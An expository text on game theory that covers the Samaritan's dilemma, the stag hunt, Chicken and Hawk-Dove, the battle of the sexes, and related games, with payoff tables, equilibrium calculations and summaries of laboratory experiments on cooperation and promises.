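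*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* argues that this game is not a dilemma, because its equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. In the table, the only outcome the Giver prefers to the equilibrium is worse for the Beneficiary. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players would be better off at another outcome. The Giver has lost a conflict of interest, and calling the game a dilemma describes it from her point of view.

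If the Giver cared only about the Beneficiary's welfare, she would be pleased to help someone who works less, because the Beneficiary likes that outcome best. Her ranking of 4 above 3 needs some other motive. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* similarly concludes that altruism alone doesn't produce the game and that one has to add a dislike of helping people who don't reciprocate. It also finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to have the "strategic courage" to refuse help.

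Sescon questions the other half of the table, the assumption that help makes people work less. In his example, a farmer who works four hours a day cuts back to two when he is given more food than he lacked. If he instead gets a small tractor and training, and has land to use them on, he works eight hours because his work is more productive. Working more is then his best response to help, and both players get their best payoff, so the dilemma disappears. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances are associated with shorter working hours overall, but with longer hours among people who already work a lot. This fits his distinction between the two kinds of help, although the shorter hours could also reflect relatives sending more money to households that have lost work.

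### Two pigs and a lever

In the Samaritan's dilemma, the player with the dominant strategy does worse than she would like, but having one can also be an advantage. The standard example is based on a 1979 report by Baldwin and Meese on pairs of pigs in a pen where pressing a panel at one end released food at the other. A pig that pressed the panel had to run the length of the pen to eat, while its companion could wait beside the food. The dominant pig, which could push the other away from the trough, did most of the pressing.

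Game theorists later added payoffs to these observations. In the economist Eric Rasmusen's textbook *Games and Information*, pressing lowers a pig's payoff by 2 units and releases 10 units of food. The small pig eats 1 unit if the big pig gets to the food first, 3 if they arrive together, and 4 if the small pig gets there first.

| | Small pig presses | Small pig waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Big pig presses** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
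| **Big pig waits** | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

Waiting is dominant for the small pig, which gets 4 instead of 1 if the big pig presses and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. The big pig has no dominant strategy, but its best response to a small pig that waits is to press, so it presses and each gets 4. The small pig reliably refuses to press because it is weak at the trough. The table came after the observation, so their agreement doesn't test the theory. The behavior also doesn't require a pig to reason about another pig's payoffs, since a big pig only needs to learn that no food arrives unless it presses.

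A small change in the payoffs can turn a game like this into a prisoner's dilemma. If the small pig eats faster and gets through 9 units before the big pig arrives, the big pig gets 1 − 2 = −1 from pressing alone, and the small pig gets 9. Waiting is then dominant for both, so neither gets any food, although pressing together would give the big pig 5 and the small pig 1. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the small pig can eat more than 8 units, because the food left for the big pig is then worth less than the effort of pressing.

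### Do people count on others to avoid dominated choices?

People, unlike pigs, may have to predict a stranger's choice the first time they play. In *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (1994), the economists Randolph Beard and Richard Beil tested whether people rely on the stranger's self-interest. Player A could take $9.75 and leave player B $3, or let B choose between an option that gave A $10 and B $5 and one that gave A $3 and B $4.75. B would lose a quarter by choosing the second option, so an A who trusted B to avoid it would let B choose.

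Two-thirds of the 35 people in A's position took the sure $9.75. Of the 12 who let B decide, 10 got $10 and 2 got $3, an average of $8.83, so taking the sure payment was the better choice. Letting B decide has a higher expected payoff only if B is more than 96% likely to choose the better option. When Beard and Beil cut the sure payment to $7, the required probability fell to 57%. Only a fifth of the A players then took the sure payment, and every B who got to decide chose the better option.

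So most people trust others to avoid dominated choices, but not completely, and less when the other player's mistake would cost them a lot. The B players' quarter was also a small amount to give up for anyone who resented being worse off than A.

### The three one-sided dilemmas

In a **one-sided dilemma** the same kind of prediction leads both players to a worse outcome. There are exactly three such games, apart from their mirror images, as proved in the section on the prisoner's dilemma. One example fits all three. Two colleagues each have a weekend to write half of a grant application, and neither will see the other's half until Monday. Row would most like to rest while Column writes, but prefers both writing to both resting, and least wants to write alone. This is the ranking T > R > P > S, so resting is dominant. Column most wants both to write, but will write only if Row does.

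The three games differ only in how guilty Column would feel about resting while Row wrote.

| | Row | Column, slightly guilty | Column, guiltier | Column, guiltiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both write | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only Row writes | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only Column writes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither writes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A slightly guilty Column still prefers resting while Row writes to having no application. A guiltier Column would rather neither wrote, and the guiltiest would rather write alone than let Row write alone. In all three cases Column rests if Row rests. Row does rest, so they end up without an application, although both would have preferred to write one together.

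Row needs to know only her own ranking, while Column must also know Row's and trust her to act on it, as in any game where only one player has a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's label "common knowledge" is therefore too strong, since it would mean that Row also knows that Column knows this, and so on without end.

The weakest assumption is that Column knows what Row will do. If the ranks in the table were cardinal payoffs, a Column in either of the first two games would do better to write if the chance that Row writes were above 1/2. For the guiltiest Column, a chance above 1/4 would be enough. People who have seen how often strangers cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma might well expect Row to write that often. But if Row rests anyway, the application is still only half written, by Column alone, and that is Row's favorite outcome.

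Row can make cooperation possible by giving up her dominant strategy first, for example by finishing her half on Saturday and sending it over. Column going first doesn't help, because Row would then rest and get 4. In Plous's perceptual dilemma, each superpower believes it is in Column's position, facing a rival that will arm whatever happens, so each waits for the other to take the first step.

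## The stag hunt: two equilibria, one better for both

In Plous's perceptual dilemma, each superpower would disarm if it trusted the other to do the same. When both players feel this way, the game is a **stag hunt**. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes early humans hunting a deer together. Each man has to stay at his post, but if a hare comes within reach he chases it, and once he has caught it he doesn't much care that the others have lost the deer. Some writers think the stag hunt is a better model of society than the prisoner's dilemma, and an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be simplified to a stag hunt.

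The usual version has two hunters. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call them Artemis and Calliope and use payoffs from the game theorist Robert Aumann:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag counts as cooperating, so R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. T is higher than P because a hunter who goes after rabbits while the other hunts stag has no competition for them.

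The ranking is R > T > P > S. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, greed is not a reason to defect, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. Fear is still a reason, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 0 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. A penalty for exploiting cooperators can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a fine of 3 for defecting against a cooperator lowers T to 2, below R.

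Neither choice is dominant, because Artemis's best response to stag is stag and her best response to rabbits is rabbits. The game has two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits, and both players prefer the first. The philosopher Brian Skyrms notes in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do.

### How confident a player has to be

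If Calliope cooperates, Artemis gains R − T by cooperating too. If Calliope defects, cooperating costs Artemis P − S. So if Artemis thinks Calliope will cooperate with probability *x*, she does better to cooperate if *x*(R − T) > (1 − *x*)(P − S), that is, if

*x* > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In Aumann's table the threshold is 7 / (1 + 7) = 7/8, so Artemis should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5% sure that Calliope will. Compared with hunting hare, hunting stag earns her 1 more if Calliope also hunts stag and 7 less if Calliope doesn't.

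This threshold is also the probability with which each player hunts stag in the mixed equilibrium, which is unstable. If slightly more than 7/8 of a large population hunt stag, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff, and people who learn from experience will switch to it until everyone hunts stag. If slightly fewer do, everyone will end up hunting rabbits.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

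Nash's definition doesn't rank the two pure equilibria. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to choose between them. An equilibrium is **payoff-dominant** if it is better for both players than the other equilibrium. In a symmetric two-by-two game, it is **risk-dominant** if its strategy is the best choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy.

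In Aumann's table, both hunting stag is payoff-dominant, but both hunting rabbits is risk-dominant, because against an opponent who tosses a coin, stag gives 4.5 on average and rabbits give 7.5. Hunting rabbits is risk-dominant whenever a player must be more than half sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. If S were 6.5 instead of 0, a player would need to be only one-third sure, and both hunting stag would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

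Risk dominance does not depend on how much the players would gain by moving from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose each hunter's payoff dropped by 3 whenever the other hunted stag. R would fall to 6 and T to 5, and the required confidence would still be 7/8, but both players would now prefer hunting rabbits together.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects the stag. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) points out that evolutionary models from the 1990s support risk dominance instead. These models assume that people occasionally choose at random. With Aumann's payoffs, a population of stag hunters shifts to rabbits if more than an eighth of them switch by mistake, while a population of rabbit hunters shifts to stag only if more than seven-eighths do.

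### Assurance and Coordination

Rousseau's hunter catches the same hare whatever the others do, so T and P are equal. If T is higher than P, the game is the stag hunt proper. If P is higher, it is one of two close relatives, which Bruns called Assurance and Coordination. P could be higher if, say, two people catch more hares by driving them towards each other.

| Game | Ranking | A player who defects wants the other to | Maximin choice |
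|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Cooperate | Defect |
| Assurance | R > P > T > S | Defect | Defect |
| Coordination | R > P > S > T | Defect | Cooperate |

All three games have the same two pure equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they cooperate. In Coordination, mutual cooperation is also always risk-dominant, because R − T is always larger than P − S. In the other two games, whether it is risk-dominant depends on the payoffs.

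The "assurance problem" that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1967 covers all three games, not only the one now called Assurance. Sen began with the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma for many people, and changed one condition, so that each person would rather cooperate if everyone else did. With two players, that leaves R > T, P > S and R > P. Swapping T and R is the smallest change to the prisoner's dilemma that satisfies these conditions, so the stag hunt is the most natural two-player version of Sen's problem. Sen argued that people in this position don't need to be forced to cooperate, only assured that the others will.

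### Aumann's argument about promises

Artemis could try to give that assurance by promising to hunt stag, but in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that her promise would be worthless. If Artemis intends to hunt stag, she wants Calliope to hunt stag too, because Artemis then gets 9 instead of 0. If Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Calliope learns nothing from it. If Calliope was less than 7/8 sure before the promise that Artemis would hunt stag, she should still hunt rabbits.

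The argument depends on T being higher than P, so it applies to every stag hunt but not to Assurance or Coordination, where a player who intends to defect wants the other to defect too and has no reason to promise to cooperate.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker wants to keep it when she expects the other player to believe it, and self-signaling if she wants the other player to believe it only when it is true. A promise to cooperate is neither in the prisoner's dilemma, both in Assurance, and self-committing but not self-signaling in the stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin still suspected that talking would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag.

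There is good reason to share their suspicion. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it. She would break it only if she thought there was more than a one-in-eight chance that Calliope would hunt rabbits anyway, so lying makes sense only for someone who doubts the lie will work. People have a reason to keep promises if everyone believes them, but not if nobody does. Both situations are consistent, and Aumann's argument doesn't determine which one people will be in.

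Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that it matters whether Artemis chooses before or after she speaks. He found Aumann's argument compelling if she chooses first. If she speaks first, she may still be open to the reasoning above.

Harsanyi and Selten had also doubted that talking would be enough to make players choose the better equilibrium, so they built payoff dominance into their definition of rationality. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to drop payoff dominance and use only risk dominance.

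### Promises in the laboratory

The first experiments with promises used a table to which Aumann's argument doesn't apply. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, set R at 1,000, T and P at 800, and S at 0. In the second half of the experiment, no pairs reached the better equilibrium without communication, 53% did when one player could announce a choice in advance, and 90% did when both could.

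In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested Aumann's argument directly. Students in Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. Before choosing, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer. The researchers compared Cooper's payoffs with a stag hunt and a game of Assurance.

| Game | R, T, P, S | Pairs in which both promised to cooperate | Of these, pairs in which both did |
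|---|---|---|---|
| T and P equal | 1000, 800, 800, 0 | 148 of 200 | 93% |
| Stag hunt | 1000, 900, 700, 0 | 130 of 200 | 25% |
| Assurance | 1000, 700, 900, 0 | 25 of 100 | 72% |

Players promised to cooperate almost as often in the stag hunt as when T and P were equal, but they kept only 45% of those promises, compared with 87% when the two payoffs were equal. Aumann's argument predicts this. Communication still helped slightly, since 18.5% of pairs reached the better equilibrium with it and 5.5% without it.

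Promises to cooperate should be credible in Assurance, and players who exchanged them mostly kept them. But about half of all announcements were for defection, the safer choice. Mutual defection gave each player 900, only 100 less than mutual cooperation, and players often used communication to make sure of the 900.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) reports a very different result from Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a choice on a slip of paper. With ten times Aumann's payoffs, 86% of pairs reached the better equilibrium, compared with 17% of pairs who couldn't communicate. To find out whether senders simply felt bound by their messages, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 12% of those who promised did.

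He also tested Farrell's idea about timing, using payoffs of R = 90, T = 80, P = 70 and S = 10. Players reached the better equilibrium in 88% of pairs when the sender wrote the message before choosing. That share fell to 38% when she had to choose first and the receiver knew it, and to 13% with no message. The 38% is an average over six groups of six people, of which two cooperated almost all the time, two almost never, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, Charness couldn't rule out that a message sent after the choice had no effect.

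The payoffs don't explain why promises worked in Barcelona and failed in Manchester. When Charness used the payoffs from the Manchester stag hunt, 84% of his pairs reached the better equilibrium. His subjects were different students and wrote on paper instead of typing, but the most interesting difference is that only one player in each pair sent a message. When both do, each has to interpret the other's promise as well as her own. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) model players who reason only a few steps ahead about each other, and conclude that letting both players send messages improves payoffs in some symmetric games and lowers them in others. But Cooper's players did better when both sent messages, so the number of senders can't be the whole explanation.

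Aumann was therefore right that the difference between T and P can affect whether people keep their promises, but wrong if he meant that promises never help in a stag hunt. Another way to reassure someone is to let them see what you did last time. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared talk with showing past actions in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Talk worked better in games where messages ought to be credible, and showing past actions worked better in the other games.

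### How the payoffs affect cooperation

When players don't communicate, the confidence a player needs only partly predicts what people do. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three games, all with R = 45, S = 0 and a required confidence of 80%. The cooperation rates below come from data collected by Dal Bó and colleagues. The top line also includes a later experiment with the same relative payoffs.

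| T | P | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |

Battalio and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. If the other player cooperates with probability *x*, the gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 15(*x* − 0.8) in the top game and 50(*x* − 0.8) in the bottom one. When fewer than 80% of people cooperate, a cooperator loses more than three times as much in the bottom game, and should learn to stop sooner.

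These games differ in other ways too. Mutual cooperation is worth 33 more than mutual defection in the top game but only 5 more in the bottom one, which is technically a game of Assurance. The later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, found that how much players lost by choosing wrongly had no effect on how often they cooperated when the range of one strategy's payoffs relative to the other's was held constant. Changing that relative range had a large effect.

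Dal Bó and colleagues varied the payoffs more systematically. They kept R at 90 and P at 60, and had 70 students at Brown University play 16 games at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the last round, with the required confidence in parentheses.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
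| **T = 65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| **T = 25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

The top two rows are stag hunts. The others are Assurance, except for the two with T = 25 and S = 30 or 40, which are Coordination. Cooperation falls as the required confidence rises, but neither the class of game nor risk dominance predicts it well. For example, 40% cooperated when T = 45 and S = 20, where cooperating is risk-dominant, compared with 50% when T = 85 and S = 40, where it isn't.

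S seems to matter more than the formula implies. Lowering it from 40 to 10 reduced cooperation by 20 to 41 percentage points in the first round and by 40 to 77 in the last. In Gächter's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, lowering S made no significant difference. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma defects whatever S is, but in a stag hunt S helps determine whether cooperating is worth the risk.

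Playing 16 games at once probably made people more cautious. When other students played only the game with T = 65 and S = 20, they cooperated significantly more often, even though defecting is risk-dominant in that game. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, at least in the first round, people cooperated more in a game when the games around it on the screen favored cooperating. Paying people in lottery tickets, which is meant to remove the effect of their attitudes to risk, changed almost nothing.

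A group's past experience also matters. Dal Bó and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments with 970 participants in total. In games where defecting is risk-dominant, some sessions ended with everyone cooperating and others with nobody cooperating. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar stag hunts and found that they settled on the better equilibrium when a convention emerged.

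### More than two hunters

Rousseau's hunters were a group, and larger groups find it harder to cooperate. As Skyrms recounts, David Hume thought that two neighbors could agree to drain a meadow they shared, but that a thousand people could not. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game for any number of players. Each player can take a guaranteed payoff or choose a risky strategy whose payoff rises with the number of people who choose it.

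Suppose the risky strategy yields 1,000 if everyone chooses it and nothing otherwise, while the safe one always yields 800. A player should take the risk only if she is more than 80% sure that everyone else will. With two hunters, that means only one other person, but with ten who decide independently, she has to be nearly 98% sure of each of the other nine.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil found a similar effect in 1990 with a game in which everyone chose a level of effort and the lowest choice in the group limited what everyone could earn. Pairs who stayed together generally reached the best equilibrium, while groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the worst. Pairs also differed from large groups in that a player with one permanent partner can encourage her by choosing high effort for a few rounds. A player who tries this in a group of 15 gives up just as much, and achieves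 nothing if even one other person chooses low effort.

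## Chicken and the battle of the sexes: two equilibria that the players rank differently

The stag hunt has two pure equilibria, and both players prefer the same one, so they only need to trust each other to aim for it. Chicken and the battle of the sexes also have two pure equilibria, but each player prefers a different one. Both players want to avoid a clash, but each wants the other to give way.

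### Chicken

The name comes from a contest between drivers. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described two very fast cars heading towards each other along the white line of a long, straight road. Whoever leaves the line first loses face, and if neither does, both drivers may die. Russell thought that East and West were playing the same game with nuclear weapons. Swerving counts as cooperating, and the payoffs could be:

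| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken the payoffs rank T > R > S > P. Greed is still a reason to defect, since a driver who expects the other to swerve gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. But fear is now a reason to swerve, because a driver who expects the other to go straight gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Each driver's best response is therefore the opposite of what the other does. In the two pure equilibria one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

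If Column swerves with probability *x*, Row expects 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*) from swerving and 7*x* from going straight. These are equal when *x* = 2/3. The general formula for the mixed equilibrium of a symmetric game gives the same answer. With the gaps written so that they are positive in Chicken, it is

(S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

Two such drivers crash one time in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of 0, each would swerve 99.9% of the time, and they would crash about once in a million encounters.

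In a large population this mixture is stable, unlike the one in the stag hunt. If more than two-thirds of drivers swerve, going straight has the higher payoff, and people who learn from experience switch to it. If fewer than two-thirds swerve, swerving has the higher payoff.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. In the usual textbook version, two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs it C. A dove only makes threatening displays, and retreats if the other attacks. A hawk wins half its fights against other hawks and loses the rest, so it gets (V − C)/2 on average. Two doves get V/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes V and leaves the dove with 0. If V = 4 and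 C = 10, the payoffs are:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If "dove" counts as cooperating, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 2, S = 0 and P = −3, so the game is Chicken. The formula gives 3 / (3 + 2) = 60% doves and 40% hawks. Whenever C is larger than V, the share of hawks is V/C.

The animals don't have to calculate anything, because the payoffs stand for offspring. A strategy is **evolutionarily stable** if, once almost every animal uses it, a rare mutant that does something else leaves fewer offspring. Let E(*x*, *y*) be the payoff of strategy *x* against strategy *y*. Then *x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *y*, one of these conditions holds:

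- E(*x*, *x*) > E(*y*, *x*), so the mutant does worse against the common strategy.
- E(*x*, *x*) = E(*y*, *x*) and E(*x*, *y*) > E(*y*, *y*), so the mutant does as well against the common strategy but worse against other mutants.

Always playing hawk fails this test, because a lone dove gets 0 while the hawks around it get −3. Always playing dove also fails, because a lone hawk gets 4 while the doves get 2. Playing hawk 40% of the time passes. Every strategy gets 1.2 against it, so the second condition applies. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability *r*, the 40% strategy gets 5(0.4 − *r*)² more than the mutant gets against itself, which is positive unless *r* is also 0.4.

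Deadlier weapons make this population better off because fights become rarer. If C rises to 20, the share of hawks falls to 20%, and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

A more valuable prize can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If V rises to 12 while C stays at 10, two hawks get 1 each, so T = 12, R = 6, P = 1 and S = 0. Fighting is now worth the risk of injury even against another hawk, so "hawk" is dominant, although two doves would get 6 each. The game changes when V passes C. At V = C, a player facing a hawk gets 0 from either strategy, which makes the game a weak prisoner's dilemma.

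The 40% figure assumes that any animal may meet any other. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, simulated players on a grid who meet only their four neighbors and copy whichever of them scored highest. When half of the players start by cooperating, play is chaotic for many Chicken-type payoffs, so changing a few players' first choices can alter the pattern across the grid.

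Animals can do better than 1.2 if they can be told apart. Suppose one animal in each contest already owns the territory, and each plays hawk as an owner and dove as an intruder. They never fight, neither gains by doing anything else, and an animal that is the owner half the time gets 2 on average. The opposite convention, in which owners retreat from intruders, is just as stable, and one species of spider follows it. The payoffs therefore don't explain why respect for owners is so much more common.

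### Committing first

The best response to a driver who is sure to go straight is to swerve, so a driver can win by making herself unable to swerve. Suppose Row throws her steering wheel out of the window and Column sees her do it. Column now gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so Column swerves. Row gets 7 just by giving up one of her options. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made this kind of commitment a central theme of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

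Committing to a move can influence the other player only if their best response depends on that move. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column's best response is always to defect, so Row gains nothing by committing to a move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she gets 1 if she binds herself to defect, the same as without a commitment, and 0 if she binds herself to cooperate. A binding promise to match whatever Column does would help her, because Column would then be choosing between 3 and 1.

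The other player must also learn of the commitment in time. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end life on Earth if anyone attacks, but plans to announce it a few days later, and an American attack begins before then. Commitment is dangerous, too, if both players try it, since two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash.

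A contestant on "Golden Balls" used commitment in a weak prisoner's dilemma. He insisted that he would steal, and promised to share the money after the show. The threat alone would have left his opponent with nothing whether the opponent split or stole, but the promise gave him a reason to split. Both contestants split.

Governments can't commit themselves as a driver can by throwing away the steering wheel, but they can threaten to run some risk of nuclear war, which is easier to believe than a threat to start one on purpose. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing face −1 and a crash −1,000. If Column refuses to yield, there is a crash with probability *r*, and otherwise Row backs down. Column expects 1 − 1,001*r* from refusing and −1 from yielding, so Column does better to yield if the risk is above about 0.2%.

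Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, describe brinkmanship as creating a risk high enough to deter the adversary but low enough to accept oneself. They model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time, and argue that both sides lost control of the risk. If so, the low threshold in the example is not reassuring, because nobody can hold the risk of war at 0.3%.

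Russell expected the game to end badly because he thought that sooner or later statesmen would find the cry of "Chicken!" harder to bear than annihilation. The payoff S would then fall below P, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which going straight is dominant.

### How people play Chicken

Most experiments on Chicken have had the same two people play many rounds. In 1966 Rapoport and Chammah published a study of five versions that differed in how bad a crash was, with P ranging from −3 to −40. In the mixed equilibrium, players cooperate more as P gets worse. Accounts of the study disagree about whether the participants did so.

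Other experiments from the 1960s gave clearer results. Minas, Scodel and colleagues (1960) compared a prisoner's dilemma with two games of Chicken. Mutual cooperation was less common and mutual defection more common in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection was also less common in the more dangerous game of Chicken than in the milder one.

Sermat (1967) tested how people respond to an opponent who always makes the same choice. In Chicken, they cooperated more with someone who always defected than with someone who always cooperated, which is consistent with their best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, people do the reverse. Self-interest doesn't explain this, because defecting gives a higher payoff against either opponent.

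Biologists often study Chicken as the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Clearing the road is worth *b* to each driver and costs *c*, which they split equally if both shovel. Then T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*/2, S = *b* − *c* and P = 0. The payoffs rank as in Chicken if *b* is larger than *c*. If *c* is between *b* and 2*b*, shoveling alone is worse than staying stuck, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

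In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) compared the two games by having 96 students at the University of Lausanne play 12 rounds in fixed, anonymous pairs, with half the students playing each game.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 400 | 300 | 0 | −100 | 29% |
| Snowdrift | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 48% |

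Greed, T − R, is 100 in both games. Against a defector, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and raises it by 100 in the snowdrift game. This reversal of fear is the most likely reason for the difference in cooperation, because R − P, the best predictor of cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, would predict more cooperation in the game where people cooperated less.

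Cooperation in the snowdrift game was also close to the 50% expected in the mixed equilibrium. This could be a coincidence, because that equilibrium assumes the game is played once and these pairs played 12 times. Only the four highest scorers in each game won money, so some students may have taken risks to finish near the top instead of trying to do well on average.

The experiment also tested a theory that men defect out of greed and women out of fear. If so, women should cooperate more than men in the snowdrift game, where fear is no reason to defect, and about as much as men in the prisoner's dilemma. Kümmerli and colleagues instead found that pairs of women cooperated more than twice as often as pairs of men in the prisoner's dilemma, with no significant difference in the snowdrift game. But Rapoport and Chammah had found that pairs of men cooperated about twice as often as pairs of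 women over 300 rounds. Because these results conflict, neither study is a safe basis for a general claim about men and women.

The snowdrift game is a milder problem than the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, two drivers who both shovel get 200 each, while one who shovels alone gets 100 and the other gets 300. The total is 400 in either case, so the pair does worse only if neither shovels. Doebeli and Hauert still call both games social dilemmas, because defectors can exploit cooperators in both.

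### The battle of the sexes

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the **battle of the sexes** in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man and a woman want to spend the evening together but can't reach each other to arrange it. He prefers a prize fight, and she prefers the ballet.

| | She goes to the fight | She goes to the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **He goes to the fight** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **He goes to the ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

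Going to the fight together and going to the ballet together are both equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If she goes to the ballet with probability *q*, he expects 2(1 − *q*) from the fight and *q* from the ballet, which are equal when *q* = 2/3. By the same reasoning, he goes to the fight with probability 2/3. They end up at the same event with probability 4/9, and each gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 that either would get if they always went together to the other's favorite event.

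Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the labels "fight" and "ballet" hide how similar the two players are. Each can either insist on their own favorite or give way to the other's. If giving way counts as cooperating, T = 2, S = 1, and R and P are both 0. As in Chicken, each player does best to insist if the other gives way and to give way if the other insists. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the mixed one. In each of the other two, one player insists and the other gives way, but the players' positions are identical, so nothing in the game determines who should do which.

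The two games differ in what happens when both players give way. In Chicken, drivers who both swerve get 6 each, their second-best payoff, so there is a tolerable compromise, though it isn't an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, if both give way, the man goes to the ballet alone and the woman goes to the fight alone, which is no better than if both had insisted.

The order of R and S also determines how bad the mixed equilibrium is. If the other player gives way with probability *c*, a player who gives way expects *c*R + (1 − *c*)S, which lies between R and S. In Chicken R is higher than S, so each player does better in the mixed equilibrium than in the pure equilibrium where they give way. In the battle of the sexes R is lower than S, so each player does worse.

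### Leader and Hero

Luce and Raiffa's table contains ties, and there is more than one way to break them. Suppose each person, if alone, would rather be at their own favorite event. The cautious choice is then to insist on it. If both insist, each gets their second-worst payoff, and both would gain if exactly one of them gave way. The one who gave way would get the second-best payoff and the other would get the best. Rapoport called this game **Hero**.

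Now suppose two drivers arrive at a junction together. Each would most like to go first, and would rather go second than have both wait. The worst outcome is for both to go. Waiting is the cautious choice, but if one driver goes instead, that driver gets the best payoff and the other gets the second best. This game is **Leader**. It differs from Chicken only in the order of R and S, because in Chicken a driver would rather both held back than have the other go first.

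Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, described four games by what happens when one player alone departs from the natural outcome:

| Archetype | Game | Natural outcome | The player who departs gets | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | Chicken | 3, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Leader | Leader | 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hero | Hero | 2, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Martyr | Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 2 | 1 | 4 |

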